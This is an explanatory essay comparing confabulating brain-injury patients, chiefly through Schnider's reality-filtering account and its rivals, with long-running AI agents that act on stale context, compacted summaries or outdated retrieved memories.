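# Temporal context confusion in confabulating patients and in AI agents acting on stale memory

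## Acting on a reality that has passed: the patients and the agents

Confabulation is a false memory report, or an action based on one, made without intent to deceive. It follows brain damage and usually accompanies amnesia, a severe loss of the ability to store or recall new memories. A small group of patients also act on memories that were once true as if they described the present. Long-running AI agents, language models that pursue a task over many steps by using other software, make a similar-looking error when they rely on a remembered file, price or task status that has since changed.

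Armin Schnider, a neurologist in Geneva, has studied such patients for about thirty years. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was hospitalized after an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery wall, burst at the front of her brain. She believed she worked at the clinic and kept leaving her therapy sessions, thinking she had patients to see. Another patient, a young lawyer with limbic encephalitis, an inflammation of brain regions that serve memory, searched desperately for her files because she thought a court was expecting her.

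Other cases are similar. A 58-year-old woman, also in hospital after a burst aneurysm, believed that she was at home and had to feed her baby, though her child was by then over 30. A tax accountant with a severe head injury walked out of the hospital because he thought a taxi was waiting downstairs to take him to a meeting with the county's financial director. A patient in Bern was sure that he was in Bordeaux. He admitted that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, but insisted that he was not crazy and knew he was there.

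People in this state can seem ordinary. A visitor who didn't know about the injury might hear a sensible account of the morning and the plans for the afternoon, and have no reason to notice that it left out the hospital. The patients typically think the date is earlier than it is, and they do not know why they are in hospital. Many deny that anything is wrong with their memory. Their general knowledge and their memories of the distant past mostly survive. Contradicting them may surprise them and lead them to look for an explanation, but it does not change what they believe is happening, so clinicians often do better to work within the belief. For example, it is easier to convince the mother that somebody has already fed the baby than that her child is over 30.

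### Four forms of confabulation

Most confabulation is not like this. Schnider distinguishes four forms, and Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, looked for each in 29 patients with amnesia after a first brain injury. The study included only patients who recalled very few words from a list after a long delay (five or fewer on one standard test, three or fewer on another).

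*Intrusions* are the mildest form of confabulation. The patient tries to recall a list of words and produces some that were never on it. Healthy people do this too, about once per test on average.

*Momentary confabulations*, the most frequently reported form, are false statements in conversation, mostly in reply to questions. Nahum and colleagues counted them with a questionnaire about the patient's own past, general knowledge, and the present time and place. For some of the questions, the only right answer is "I don't know." Healthy people normally don't confabulate on the questionnaire at all.

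*Fantastic confabulations* are nonsensical or contradict common ideas of what is possible. Only one of the 29 patients produced them, a 34-year-old man whose brain had been short of oxygen during a cardiac arrest. For weeks he told the staff about his missions as a spy. He once insisted that armed soldiers had landed a helicopter in his garden the day before and tried to kill him. Clinicians have seen such confabulations in patients with severe psychosis, dementia or acute confusion.

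The relevant form here is *behaviourally spontaneous confabulation*, in which patients act on their false ideas, at least from time to time, and are disoriented about time, place and their own situation. Ten of the 29 met this description. Five of the ten repeatedly tried to leave the unit to go to work, and a sixth tried to leave for the airport. One woman prepared for dinner guests, and one man thought he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly.

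The word "spontaneous" can mislead, because some patients volunteer false stories without acting on them, and those who do act also confabulate when questioned. Acting on the false stories, together with disorientation, sets the fourth form apart. Nahum and colleagues measured disorientation with 20 questions about person, place, situation and time, of which healthy people get at least 16 right. The ten patients scored between 5 and 13, and the other amnesic patients, excluding the man with the spy stories, scored between 13 and 20. Disorientation was one of the criteria for putting a patient in the group, so the gap partly reflects how the group was defined.

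Individual patients in the series do not fit a single scale of severity with the four forms as its steps. A man who had suffered oxygen loss produced 20 intrusions, more than anyone else, yet he was well oriented and did not belong to the group that acted on false ideas. A man with Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome, a brain disease caused by lack of vitamin B1 and common in heavy drinkers, produced no intrusions but did belong to that group.

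Schnider, in *Confabulation and Reality Filtering*, calls behaviourally spontaneous confabulation rare. Korsakoff described it more than a century ago in malnourished alcoholic patients. Today doctors report it most often after a ruptured aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery (a short vessel joining the arteries of the two hemispheres at the front of the brain), head injury or encephalitis. In the Geneva series of ten patients, the cause was a ruptured aneurysm in four, oxygen loss in two, Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome in two, a stroke in one and limbic encephalitis in one.

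Schnider argues that the location of the damage matters more than its cause. Leaving aside dementia and confusional states, every known patient with a circumscribed lesion had damage to the posterior medial part of the orbitofrontal cortex, the region of the frontal lobe above the eyes, or to areas directly connected with it. At least three patients in the series of Nahum and colleagues had orbitofrontal lesions but did not act on false ideas, though that label is too broad to show whether the damage reached the posterior medial part.

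Confabulating patients feel strongly that they are right and resist confrontation with the truth, according to the clinical trial *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*. The trial distinguishes confabulations of memory from misidentifications, such as the belief that a familiar person is someone else. The two often occur in the same patient, but only confabulations of memory are relevant here.

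The other feature is that the false ideas, Schnider reports, mostly come from real experiences, above all habits. The psychiatrist had treated patients for a living, and the mother had once had a baby who needed feeding. So the memory itself may be sound enough, but the patient takes it as belonging to the present rather than to an earlier period or episode. This error is called temporal context confusion.

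That description fits some cases less well than others. The man who wanted to arrange a funeral had a living wife and daughter, so the idea cannot have come from an earlier funeral of theirs. The psychiatrist applied her old routine to the clinic where she was now a patient. Another patient recalled events spanning more than 25 years as one episode, which made his account sound bizarre even though its parts were plausible. The word "mostly" in Schnider's claim is therefore important. Researchers also disagree about why the confusion arises. Schnider thinks the brain fails to filter out memories that do not refer to the present, while others look for different explanations.

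### What a long-running agent remembers with

A language model takes in text and produces text. Training gives it a lot of general knowledge, which ordinary use does not change. Any information it needs to consider about the current task must be in the text it receives.

An agent consists of such a model and a program that runs it in a loop. The program sends the model a task. The model may respond with a request to use a tool, for example to read a file or query a database. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model for the next step. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) represent the text before step *t* as a sequence that starts with the initial prompt, followed by each action and the observation it returned, up to step *t* − 1. Each observation is a snapshot, so if someone later edits a file the agent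 has read, the copy in the sequence does not change.

Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* defines the *context window* as all the text that the model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to a working memory. The window has a limited size, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Long tasks quickly fill the context window. For *Context engineering*, Isabella He (2026) built a demonstration agent that had to compare eight review articles on the biology of ageing. Each ran to about 41,000 tokens, so reading all eight added some 329,000 tokens to the history before the agent had written anything. Models also tend to recall details less accurately as the text grows, well before it reaches the hard limit. Developers can drop old tool results and let the agent fetch them again if needed. For everything else, they rely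 on compaction and stored notes, which determine what information the agent can use later.

*Compaction* replaces a long history with a summary. In the procedure that Anthropic describes for conversations, the application holds back the user's next message when the context window is nearly full. It gives the model the conversation so far, asks for a summary, replaces the conversation with that summary, and then passes on the message. Coding agents also compact their histories and resume work from the summary. *REMORY* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI as examples. The summary can leave out a lot, including details whose importance shows only later. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that nobody can detect an error in the summary from the summary alone. Finding one requires consulting the original history or checking the current state of the world.

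*Stored notes* carry information from one session to the next. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that every Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, and that two kinds of file carry information over: instructions the user writes, and notes the model writes based on the user's corrections and preferences. Other systems keep much larger stores of summaries, extracted facts and records of past work. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) lists preferences, task state and factual updates as typical contents, and points out that a store may contain both an old fact and its later correction.

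A large store is of no use unless the right part of it gets back into the window. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) accordingly places the bottleneck in retrieval, since storage is plentiful and the window is small. The common method is *retrieval by similarity*. A separate model turns each stored note into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. It does the same with the question. The program then scores each note by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

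score(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|),

where *q* is the vector of the question and *m* that of the note, and it puts the highest-scoring notes into the context.

This formula has no term for time. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has stored the statement that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and, later, the statement that he rides for TotalEnergies. When someone asks which team he rides for now, both statements match the question about equally well because both name Sagan and a team, so small differences in wording determine which ranks first. Across 468 real facts that had changed over the years, a plain similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53 percent of the questions.

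The relevant update may also look nothing like the question. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that he enjoys cycling to work every day, then mentions months later that he broke his leg playing basketball. If he then asks for help with his commute, a similarity search may well retrieve the memory about cycling but miss the one about his broken leg.

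### Stale records

A *stale record* is an entry in an agent's context or stored memory that was correct when written and no longer is. Liu and colleagues define staleness formally for tool results. If an agent reads a resource *R* at step *i* and receives the observation *o*, then *o* is stale at a later step *j* if it is still in the context and reading *R* at step *j* would return something different. The definition used here also covers notes and summaries.

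In their main example, an agent maintains the code of an online shop and reads a configuration file that gives free shipping to orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no.

An agent that looks up a share price may repeat the figure when the user returns to the subject half an hour later, though it may already be out of date. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) lists stock markets among the environments that can change within seconds or minutes.

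An agent's note about the status of a task can become outdated. Suppose an agent notes that a pull request, a proposed change to shared code, is awaiting approval. A colleague approves it that afternoon. The next morning, the agent reads its note and sends the colleague a reminder.

The phrase "correct when written" excludes entries that were wrong from the start, such as a number garbled in a summary during compaction. Age alone does not make a record stale. A record of the Earth's radius is as accurate after a year as after a minute, and Cheng and colleagues count it as a fault when an agent looks up such a fact again for no reason. But an agent often has little to help it tell stale records from those that still hold. Cheng and colleagues argue that, by default, agents treat the context as stationary and ignore the time that passes between messages. A stale record does no damage until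 an agent acts on it, which involves several steps, any of which can go wrong.

The mother and the shop agent each have a record that was once accurate, assume it is still true, and act on it. Many other errors fit this description, including that of a healthy person who drives to a shop that closed last week. The description therefore isn't enough to establish that the patients' and agents' errors share a structure, meaning that the same kind of operation fails in both. If they do share one, a finding about either would be some evidence about the other.

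A quick answer would be risky because the cases differ in what evidence of the change was available. The man in Bern could see out of the window and said himself that the view was wrong, and the assistant with the cycling user had been told about the broken leg. The shop agent, however, had received no sign that anyone had changed the file.

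## Schnider's account: the brain fails to rule out memories that do not refer to now

The man in Bern could see that the view did not look like Bordeaux, but on Schnider's account his reasoning came too late. Before he could weigh the view against his belief, another process should have marked the thought of Bordeaux as unrelated to the present, but it failed because his brain was damaged.

### A filter that works by exclusion

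Almost anything can bring up a memory. A hospital corridor might remind a psychiatrist of her rounds, and a crying child might remind a mother of feeding her own. Healthy people have such associations all day without acting on them, and they seldom notice anything to hold back. Schnider attributes this to a process he calls *reality filtering*, which signals when an activated memory does not refer to the present. He places it in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex.

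The filter produces a signal only when a memory does not fit the present. It does not determine which memories arise or mark the ones that fit, so the brain treats any memory that triggers no signal as current. Schnider calls any thought marked by the signal a "fantasy", even if it is an accurate memory.

If the signal is missing, memories of the past, thoughts about the present and plans for the future all feel as if they concern the present. This would explain why the patients can seem ordinary for long stretches, since their behaviour fits the situation whenever the thought that comes to mind does. A patient who is a psychiatrist and believes she works at the clinic can behave sensibly there until somebody expects her to attend a therapy session as a patient.

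The account also offers a reason for the patients' certainty. Brain-wave recordings from healthy people suggest that the filter acts within about 300 milliseconds, before the person recognizes what the memory is about. The memory therefore already feels current or not by the time the person can think about it. Healthy people are just as certain of where they are, and their certainty doesn't come from reasoning either.

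Schnider proposes that a healthy brain stores a passing thought marked as only a thought, so the person knows the next day that it never happened. Without the filter, the thought enters memory in the same form as a real event. Consistent with this, confabulating patients sometimes recall things they have only talked about as if they had lived through them.

A person can rule out a memory that does not refer to now without knowing when or where they acquired it. The psychiatrist only needed to sense that her memories of seeing patients were not about the present, even if she could not remember the year she saw her last patient. Schnider thinks this is a separate and simpler ability.

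### The repeated recognition task

Schnider tested the idea with the repeated recognition task, which uses pictures to create memories that are accurate but out of date. People watch a series of pictures and say, for each one, whether they have already seen it in the current run. Later they see the same pictures in a different order and answer the same question, counting only repetitions within the new run.

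A short example shows how the two runs differ. The last column gives the answers of someone who says "yes" to any picture that looks familiar.

| Run | Picture | Correct answer | Answer from familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kite | no | no |
| 1 | spoon | no | no |
| 1 | horse | no | no |
| 1 | kite | yes | yes |
| 1 | lamp | no | no |
| 1 | spoon | yes | yes |
| 2 | horse | no | yes (wrong) |
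| 2 | lamp | no | yes (wrong) |
| 2 | kite | no | yes (wrong) |
| 2 | lamp | yes | yes |
| 2 | spoon | no | yes (wrong) |
| 2 | horse | yes | yes |

In run 1, a picture looks familiar only if it has already appeared in that run, so someone who relies on familiarity gets all six answers right. In run 2, every picture looks familiar. The person has seen the horse before, but that was an hour ago, so the memory has no bearing on the question. Someone who relies on familiarity now gets only two answers right, and all four errors are *false positives*, "yes" answers to pictures that have not yet appeared in the run.

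Healthy people answer about as fast in run 2 as in run 1, make very few false positives, and report no particular effort.

Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, gave the task to patients in Bern. They had recruited 16 people with severe amnesia and identified six who acted on their confabulations. A patient who said he was going to give a speech in parliament counted only if he acted on this belief, such as by packing a suitcase. The researchers called these six patients spontaneous confabulators. Schnider now calls the condition behaviourally spontaneous confabulation.

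Each run had 120 presentations of drawings of familiar things, each lasting two seconds. Eight drawings came back five times each, with an average of 20 presentations in between, well beyond what short-term memory can hold. The rest appeared once. In the second run, an hour later, eight drawings that had appeared once now came back repeatedly, and the eight that had repeated in the first run appeared once. The researchers told the patients to forget that they had taken a similar test.

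One of the six confabulators was no longer available when the researchers devised the second run. They compared the other five with the ten remaining amnesic patients and ten healthy people. They used the TCC score, which is how much the ratio of false positives to hits ("yes" answers to real repetitions) rose from run 1 to run 2. Dividing by hits partly adjusts for people who say "yes" a lot.

Every confabulator had a higher score than every other amnesic patient and every healthy person. The amnesic patients who did not act on false ideas scored about the same as the healthy people. There were only five confabulators, but if the scores had nothing to do with confabulation, the chance that these five would have the five highest scores among the 15 patients would be 1 in 3,003.

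The scores also seemed to follow the severity of confabulation. They rose most steeply in the three patients who confabulated most severely, and a man who had only just qualified as a confabulator scored close to the other amnesic patients. However, the researchers judged severity by clinical impression and did not measure it.

The sixth confabulator had taken a different test, in which she learned two lists of words an hour apart and was tested an hour after the second. When she saw a word from each list side by side, she could not tell which she had learned first, although she could distinguish the words she had learned from other words.

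The same study gave the researchers reasons to set aside some simpler explanations, including that the confabulators had stored less than the other patients. The two groups did about equally well on three recognition tests, which used familiar drawings, meaningless designs and invented words, and some confabulators scored in the normal range. The confabulators also did no worse on tests of fluency and resisting distraction, which are common measures of frontal lobe function.

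Another possibility was that the patients made things up to cover gaps in memory. To test this, the researchers mixed 15 questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?", with questions about real things. Healthy people answered an average of 0.8 of the fake questions, the other amnesic patients 1.1 and the confabulators 3.2. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test included only five confabulators and could easily have missed a real difference. However, two of the five answered none of the fake questions, so a general urge to fill gaps cannot be necessary for the condition.

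The TCC score also did not correlate with the number of intrusions. The mother who wanted to feed her baby produced no intrusions, yet she had one of the three steepest rises. Another woman produced 37 intrusions but never acted on a false belief.

### Failed suppression or weak encoding

A high TCC score shows that a patient confuses the two runs, but not why. An old memory may intrude because the brain fails to suppress it, or because the brain stored the new experience too weakly to compete with it.

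Schnider at first favoured an explanation of the second kind. In *Disorientation in amnesia*, also published in 1996, Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod suggested that the patients fail to store the temporal order of new information. They described this as a lack of salience, meaning that recent events don't stand out in these patients' memory as they normally would. They thought a fault in retrieval was unlikely because it should have affected old memories too, yet many of the patients gave precise accounts of the distant past.

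Three years later, Schnider had changed his mind. In *Spontaneous confabulators fail to suppress currently irrelevant memory traces* (1999), he and Ptak extended the task to four runs, separated by gaps of 1, 5 and 30 minutes. The study included six confabulators, 12 amnesic patients who did not confabulate and ten healthy people, according to Relkin's commentary, *A Mechanism of Confabulation Revealed*.

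The two explanations lead to different predictions. If confabulators store new experiences too weakly, they should often miss that a picture has repeated within a run, and so score fewer hits than other amnesic patients. If they fail to suppress old memories, their hits should be no worse than those of other amnesic patients, but their false positives should increase from run to run. Each run makes the pictures more familiar, and only the ability to rule out earlier runs keeps that familiarity from misleading people.

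Schnider and Ptak found that the confabulators detected repetitions as accurately as the other amnesic patients but made more false positives from run to run. The half-hour break before the last run did not reduce these errors. Neither the healthy people nor the other amnesic patients showed this increase.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with meaningless geometric designs. The interference was weaker than with pictures of real objects, as Relkin notes, but still present. Since the patients had no personal history with these designs, they could only have been confusing one run with another, not mixing in memories of kites and horses from their own lives.

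The result is strong evidence against the idea that the confabulators' memories of recent experiences are too faint, because faint memories should have reduced their hits. It is weaker evidence against the idea that those memories lack a date. Hits measure only whether a person has stored a picture, so a patient who remembered every picture but never stored which run it belonged to would also score normal hits and a growing number of false positives.

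The patients' histories give a better argument against missing dates as the explanation. The mother's memories of feeding her baby were about thirty years old, and her brain was healthy when it stored them, so they should have included the usual information about time. A failure to date new experiences does not readily explain why she mistook such an old memory for the present, whereas a failure to rule out old memories does. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is essential for storing new memories, can leave people with very little recent memory. But as Schnider and colleagues pointed out, this amnesia does not come with the same kind of confabulation, so weak storage alone is evidently not enough to cause it.

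### Disorientation and recovery

The task tests memory for drawings seen an hour earlier, whereas the confabulation about the baby concerns a child who grew up decades ago. Separating two groups of patients in a laboratory therefore doesn't show that the task measures something relevant to their daily lives. Schnider argues that it does, based on the task's relation to disorientation and on what happens when patients recover.

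Disoriented patients' answers about the date and their surroundings can change from one interview to the next, and some of them are right. This makes more sense if the patients have several candidate answers in memory and cannot tell which one applies now. The explanation that once seemed obvious, that amnesic patients cannot store the information they need to stay oriented, does not easily account for this pattern.

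In the disorientation study, Schnider and colleagues compared the two explanations in 21 amnesic patients with various kinds of brain damage. They gave each patient a 20-question orientation test. Fourteen patients were disoriented, three of them only about time. All 21 patients knew who they were. Run 1 of the recognition task measured how well the patients could store new information, and the rise in errors from run 1 to run 2 measured how much they confused the two runs.

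Storage predicted the orientation score moderately well (*r* = 0.54), accounting for about 29 percent of the variation between patients. Confusion between the runs predicted it far better (*r* = 0.90), accounting for about 81 percent. Confusion was also the better predictor of orientation to time, place and situation separately. Several measures of frontal lobe function did not predict orientation.

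The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers did not give run 2 to three patients who did very badly in run 1. Poor storage would be the most likely cause of any disorientation in these patients. The correlation of 0.90 therefore comes from 18 patients who could all store something. The correlation is very strong for such patients, though the researchers acknowledged that correlations do not prove causes.

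The location of the damage supported the distinction. Patients who confused the runs had damage to the medial orbitofrontal cortex or to the basal forebrain, a region just behind it. Patients who stored information poorly but kept the runs apart had damage in various places outside these two regions. The groups had only two to five patients each. Schnider, Treyer and Buck (2000), in *Selection of Currently Relevant Memories by the Human Posterior Medial Orbitofrontal Cortex*, provide some independent support. They used brain imaging in healthy people to link the later runs to activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex.

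Recovery is a harder test than a comparison between groups of patients, because groups can differ in many ways unrelated to confabulation, while patients who recover can be compared with their earlier selves. Schnider's team re-examined eight confabulators 18 months after the onset of their illness (*Recovery from spontaneous confabulations parallels recovery of temporal confusion in memory*, 2000). Seven eventually stopped confabulating, and their ability to tell the runs of the task apart recovered in parallel. The eighth, who had extensive damage to the orbitofrontal cortex and damage to the perirhinal cortex, a memory region in the temporal lobe, was still confabulating and failing the task after more than three years.

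Scores on ordinary memory tests and tests of planning and control did not follow the course of the confabulations in this way. This matters because people recovering from a brain injury tend to improve at many things at once, so a parallel with a single test would otherwise mean little. The difference was clearest in patients with damage to the basal forebrain, who confabulated for several months and then stopped. They regained their sense of the present although they remained amnesic.

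The patients with smaller lesions confined to the orbitofrontal cortex stopped confabulating first and did best overall. The study cannot show whether the patients recovered because the filter did, since both recoveries could reflect healing of the same area. But task performance and confabulation changed together within individual patients, which a comparison between groups would not have shown.

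### Expectations that keep failing

The evidence so far concerns whether a filter fails, but it doesn't explain how a piece of cortex could detect that a memory does not refer to the present. Schnider's proposal starts from the way confabulating patients keep expecting, day after day, things that don't happen. The psychiatrist never found her patients, and the judges and colleagues the lawyer expected never appeared, yet both had the same expectation the next time, as strong as before.

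An animal that behaved like this would have a problem with *extinction*, learning to give up an expectation because the expected outcome no longer occurs. A monkey that has learned to find food under one of two objects will keep choosing that object for a while after the experimenter stops putting food there, and then give up. *Confabulation and the sense of reality*, a summary of a talk by Schnider, describes extinction as the capacity that apparently underlies reality filtering. The brain could then keep thought in step with reality by using the mechanism that registers when an expected reward fails to arrive, and would need no special one. Extinction is evolutionarily very old, and even sea slugs and fruit flies are capable of it.

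Schnider draws on two studies of monkeys. In 1969 Butter removed different parts of the frontal lobes in rhesus monkeys and found that only damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex caused a specific difficulty in extinction. In 1981 Rosenkilde, Bauer and Fuster recorded from single nerve cells and found that this area has an especially high density of cells that fire when an expected reward does not come. Schnider suggests that such cells signal that a memory does not belong to the present, and proposes calling them "reality neurons".

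The recordings alone can be interpreted in more than one way, so evidence from patients was important. In the disorientation study, Schnider and colleagues had cited the same work as evidence that orbitofrontal cells respond to things that matter for behaviour. They used it to support the encoding explanation that Schnider later dropped.

Nahum, Ptak, Leemann and Schnider tested this account in 2009 with a task in which amnesic patients saw two faces and had to predict which one would have a target on its nose. After a patient had learned to choose the right face, the target stopped appearing there, and the patient had to switch to the other one. The patients who confused reality learned the original rule as well as the other amnesic patients did, but they had significantly more difficulty switching when the target failed to appear. Across all the patients, this difficulty correlated strongly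 with disorientation, and other cognitive measures did not.

Switching to the other face involves giving up the old choice and learning that the new one is right. Nahum, Gabriel and Schnider (2011), in *Human Processing of Behaviorally Relevant and Irrelevant Absence of Expected Rewards*, emphasize that disorientation and behaviourally spontaneous confabulation went with failure to give up the old choice, not with how well patients then learned the new association. As the account requires, the patients can take in new facts to some extent but do not let go of old ones.

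A mother who gets up to feed her baby is not really looking for a reward, so it matters whether the signal depends on disappointment. Nahum, Gabriel and Schnider examined this in 18 healthy people, who guessed which of two coloured rectangles hid a gamble. A correct guess sometimes won a little money and sometimes won nothing. At other times, they won nothing because the gamble had moved, and they needed to choose the other rectangle next time.

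The participants disliked the two kinds of empty result about equally and expected them about equally often. But only the kind that called for a change of choice produced a distinct early brain response, which the researchers traced to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex. They estimated this location from electrodes on the scalp, so it is less certain than a recording from the area itself. The response suggests that the area is sensitive to whether an expectation still holds, not just to whether something pleasant failed to happen.

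The hypothesis's largest step is from outcomes to memories. In extinction, an animal expects something, waits, and gets nothing. The reality filter is supposed to act on a memory a fraction of a second after it comes up, before any expected outcome could fail to occur. Schnider supports the link partly by pointing out that missing outcomes and outdated memories produce similar brain responses at a similar moment. This suggests a shared process, but different processes can produce similar brain waves. Past failures may also change a memory lastingly, with the change taking effect whenever the memory returns. The face task doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. It shows that the two failures occur in the same patients, as they might if one caused the other or if the same lesion caused both.

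Schnider recommends animal experiments to examine the process more closely. Such experiments have been rare because animals soon lose interest in taking part once they stop getting a reward.

### Dopamine

If the filter uses the same circuits as reward, drugs that act on those circuits should also affect the filter. Dopamine is a chemical messenger central to those circuits. When an expected reward fails to arrive, some orbitofrontal cells fire more, while dopamine cells deep in the brain briefly fire less. Schnider reasoned that extra dopamine would interfere with this dip and make it harder to rule out old memories.

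His team tested the prediction on healthy people, using a very difficult version of the recognition task because healthy people hardly ever fail the ordinary one. The participants took either levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or risperidone, which blocks dopamine's effects. Schnider reports that they made more false positives on levodopa than on risperidone, and that the effect was specific to this kind of error.

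This fits the prediction, and it is one of the few findings that show the filter responding to an experimental intervention. But the two drugs have opposite effects on dopamine signaling, so the difference between them does not show whether levodopa weakened the filter or risperidone strengthened it. It also does not show that excess dopamine causes the patients' condition. Schnider mentions that people with schizophrenia who were actively hallucinating also failed the recognition task, and that many researchers suspect schizophrenia involves excess dopamine. He adds that the role of other neurotransmitters in reality filtering is entirely unknown.

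### Where the account stops

Schnider acknowledges that the task depends on patients remembering something of run 1. A patient with extremely severe amnesia may store nothing from that run, so every picture in run 2 looks new and there is no earlier memory to confuse it with. Such patients can pass the task and still confuse reality, so a good score does not rule the condition out. They did fail the extinction test, which suggests that the problem lies in the task and not in the theory.

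A patient's strategy can also hide the confusion. One man was so wary of the second run that he refused to call any picture a repetition, which kept his false positives at zero. When the examiners repeated the test and told him that correct recognitions would count too, the usual confusion appeared. Schnider also notes that the task may predict reality confusion poorly in groups of patients who share a disease but differ in the severity of their memory problems, whereas his own studies had matched patients for the severity of their amnesia.

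The anatomy presents a more serious difficulty. Only a minority of people with a typical disease and an orbitofrontal lesion develop lasting reality confusion. Nearly all who develop it after such a lesion eventually recover, sometimes after many months, though the destroyed tissue does not grow back. Schnider wonders whether some people have their reality neurons concentrated in the area that a burst aneurysm tends to damage, and whether other areas can take over with time. Nobody has tested either idea in patients, so the account explains what goes wrong in patients who confuse reality, but not yet why so many others with similar damage are spared.

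It is also unclear what information the filter uses. To mark a memory as outdated, the brain must have some indication of what the present is like. Schnider asks what qualifies a real-world memory as belonging to the present, and whether sight, for example, counts for more than touch, but he leaves both questions open. In the recognition task the present is the current run, whereas in a hospital it consists of a building, a date, an injury and the absence of a job, some of which the man in Bern could see clearly.

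Finally, the account covers only one form of confabulation. Intrusions occur independently of this form, and only a fairly small proportion of patients who make false statements in conversation have a failing filter. Relkin objects to the account by citing an old bedside test, in which the examiner holds his hands apart as if stretching a string between them and asks the patient whether he can see the purple string. Confabulating patients often say that they can. They have no earlier string to confuse with the present, so Relkin concludes that confabulation must involve more than mixing up past and present. Schnider could accept this, because answering a leading question is not acting on a false belief. But some patients who say they see the string may also try to leave for work, and the filter would then explain only part of what is wrong with them.

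Schnider, Nahum and Ptak (2017), in *What does extinction have to do with confabulation?*, restrict the account to acute damage in a limited part of the brain. People with degenerative dementia can also act on outdated ideas and lose track of where they are, but their confusion is not associated with a failure of the filter. The same behaviour, such as leaving the hospital to go to a job that ended long ago, may therefore have different causes in different patients.

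## Rival accounts: faulty retrieval, lost sources, a disturbed sense of time, and motive

In 1889 Korsakoff described his patients as confusing "old recollections with present impressions". Most researchers would accept this as a description of many confabulations, but they disagree about what causes the confusion, and some think it is a side effect of a more general problem. Dalla Barba and Kopelman (2016), in *Confabulations and related disorders*, distinguish four main explanations: faulty retrieval, poor monitoring of where memories come from, a disturbed sense of personal time, and motive. They regard Schnider's account as compatible with the explanation based on personal time, despite some important differences.

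These accounts are not all based on the same kind of patient. Schnider's is based on people who act on false ideas. In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), from his group, object that the rival accounts treat confabulation as purely verbal, whether or not the patients also confuse reality. Dalla Barba and Kopelman raise the related problem that few studies report how much their patients confabulate, so someone with one or two false memories may count the same as someone who confabulates on every kind of question. Evidence against an account may therefore come from patients it was not meant to explain.

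### Strategic retrieval

Many confabulations combine parts of several memories. Moscovitch (1989), who introduced the retrieval account, cites criteria that Talland proposed in 1965. In Talland's view, a confabulation draws mainly on things the patient really experienced or thought, which the mechanisms of normal remembering modify and recombine. Moving a single intact memory to the wrong date would not produce such a mixture.

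Moscovitch distinguishes two ways of remembering. In *associative retrieval*, a cue brings up a memory without effort, as when someone hears a school friend's name and pictures her face. In *strategic retrieval*, a person deliberately searches for a memory and checks what the search brings up. People need strategic retrieval when the cue alone does not produce the answer, for example when they are asked what they did the weekend before last.

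Answering that question takes three steps. The person first turns it into a better cue, perhaps by working out that it was the last weekend of the month. She then searches with this cue, and a lunch at her sister's house comes to mind. Finally, she checks this memory, and if she remembers that her sister was abroad at the time, she rejects it and searches again. Burgess and Shallice proposed a similar model in 1996, in which some processes describe the memory being sought, others edit what comes back, and others apply general reasoning to the result.

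On this account, damage to the orbitofrontal cortex and the neighbouring ventromedial frontal cortex disrupts strategic retrieval but leaves associative retrieval working. Patients then accept the first idea that comes to mind. A woman who has been in hospital for a month may describe a family lunch when asked about her weekend, because she never checks that answer against where she has been. Patients sometimes notice that their stories contradict themselves, and may then explain the contradictions away with what Moscovitch calls secondary confabulations.

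Searching and checking are useful for any memory, whether or not it has a date. So, as Dalla Barba and Kopelman point out, patients whose strategic retrieval has failed should confabulate about general knowledge as well as about their own past, provided that both are equally demanding to retrieve. This condition matters because general knowledge often needs no search. Most people can name the capital of France at once, but telling a long story in the right order, without mixing in parts of other stories, takes more control.

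In a 2006 study, Gilboa, Moscovitch and colleagues asked participants to retell fairy tales and Bible stories. The participants were four people who confabulated after an aneurysm, eight who had had an aneurysm but did not confabulate, and up to 16 healthy people. The confabulators mixed in details from other stories.

A purely temporal account has difficulty explaining why patients mix up fairy tales. A fairy tale is neither past nor present, so someone who puts the three bears' porridge into "Little Red Riding Hood" has not mistaken an earlier period for now. Most people learn these stories as children, so the patients stored them long before the injury, and poor storage of new information cannot explain the mixture either.

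In a further experiment, the researchers presented true and implausible story details and asked participants which ones they recognized and how confident they were. This separates checking from searching, because participants only have to accept or reject the details they are given. A patient who searches badly but checks well should do much better on this task than when retelling the story. A patient whose checking has failed should still accept wrong details, and the confidence ratings can show whether those details feel right to the patient or are only guesses.

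Schnider could set these errors aside, as he could the purple string, because the patients do not act on them. The same injury might well damage both the filter and strategic retrieval. He could also extend "the present" to include the story the patient is telling, much as it includes the current run in his recognition task. The filter would then reject the porridge as irrelevant to Little Red Riding Hood. But that would turn the filter for time into a general check on whether a memory is relevant to what the person is doing, which is close to what the retrieval account proposes.

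Gilboa later narrowed this account. In *Strategic retrieval, confabulations, and delusions* (2009), he argues that confabulation arises only when several processes fail together. Three are essential: a rapid, preconscious "feeling of rightness" about a memory, a slower conscious editor, and control over whether to act on the memory. The last matters here because a check only on what people say would not explain why some patients walk out of the hospital.

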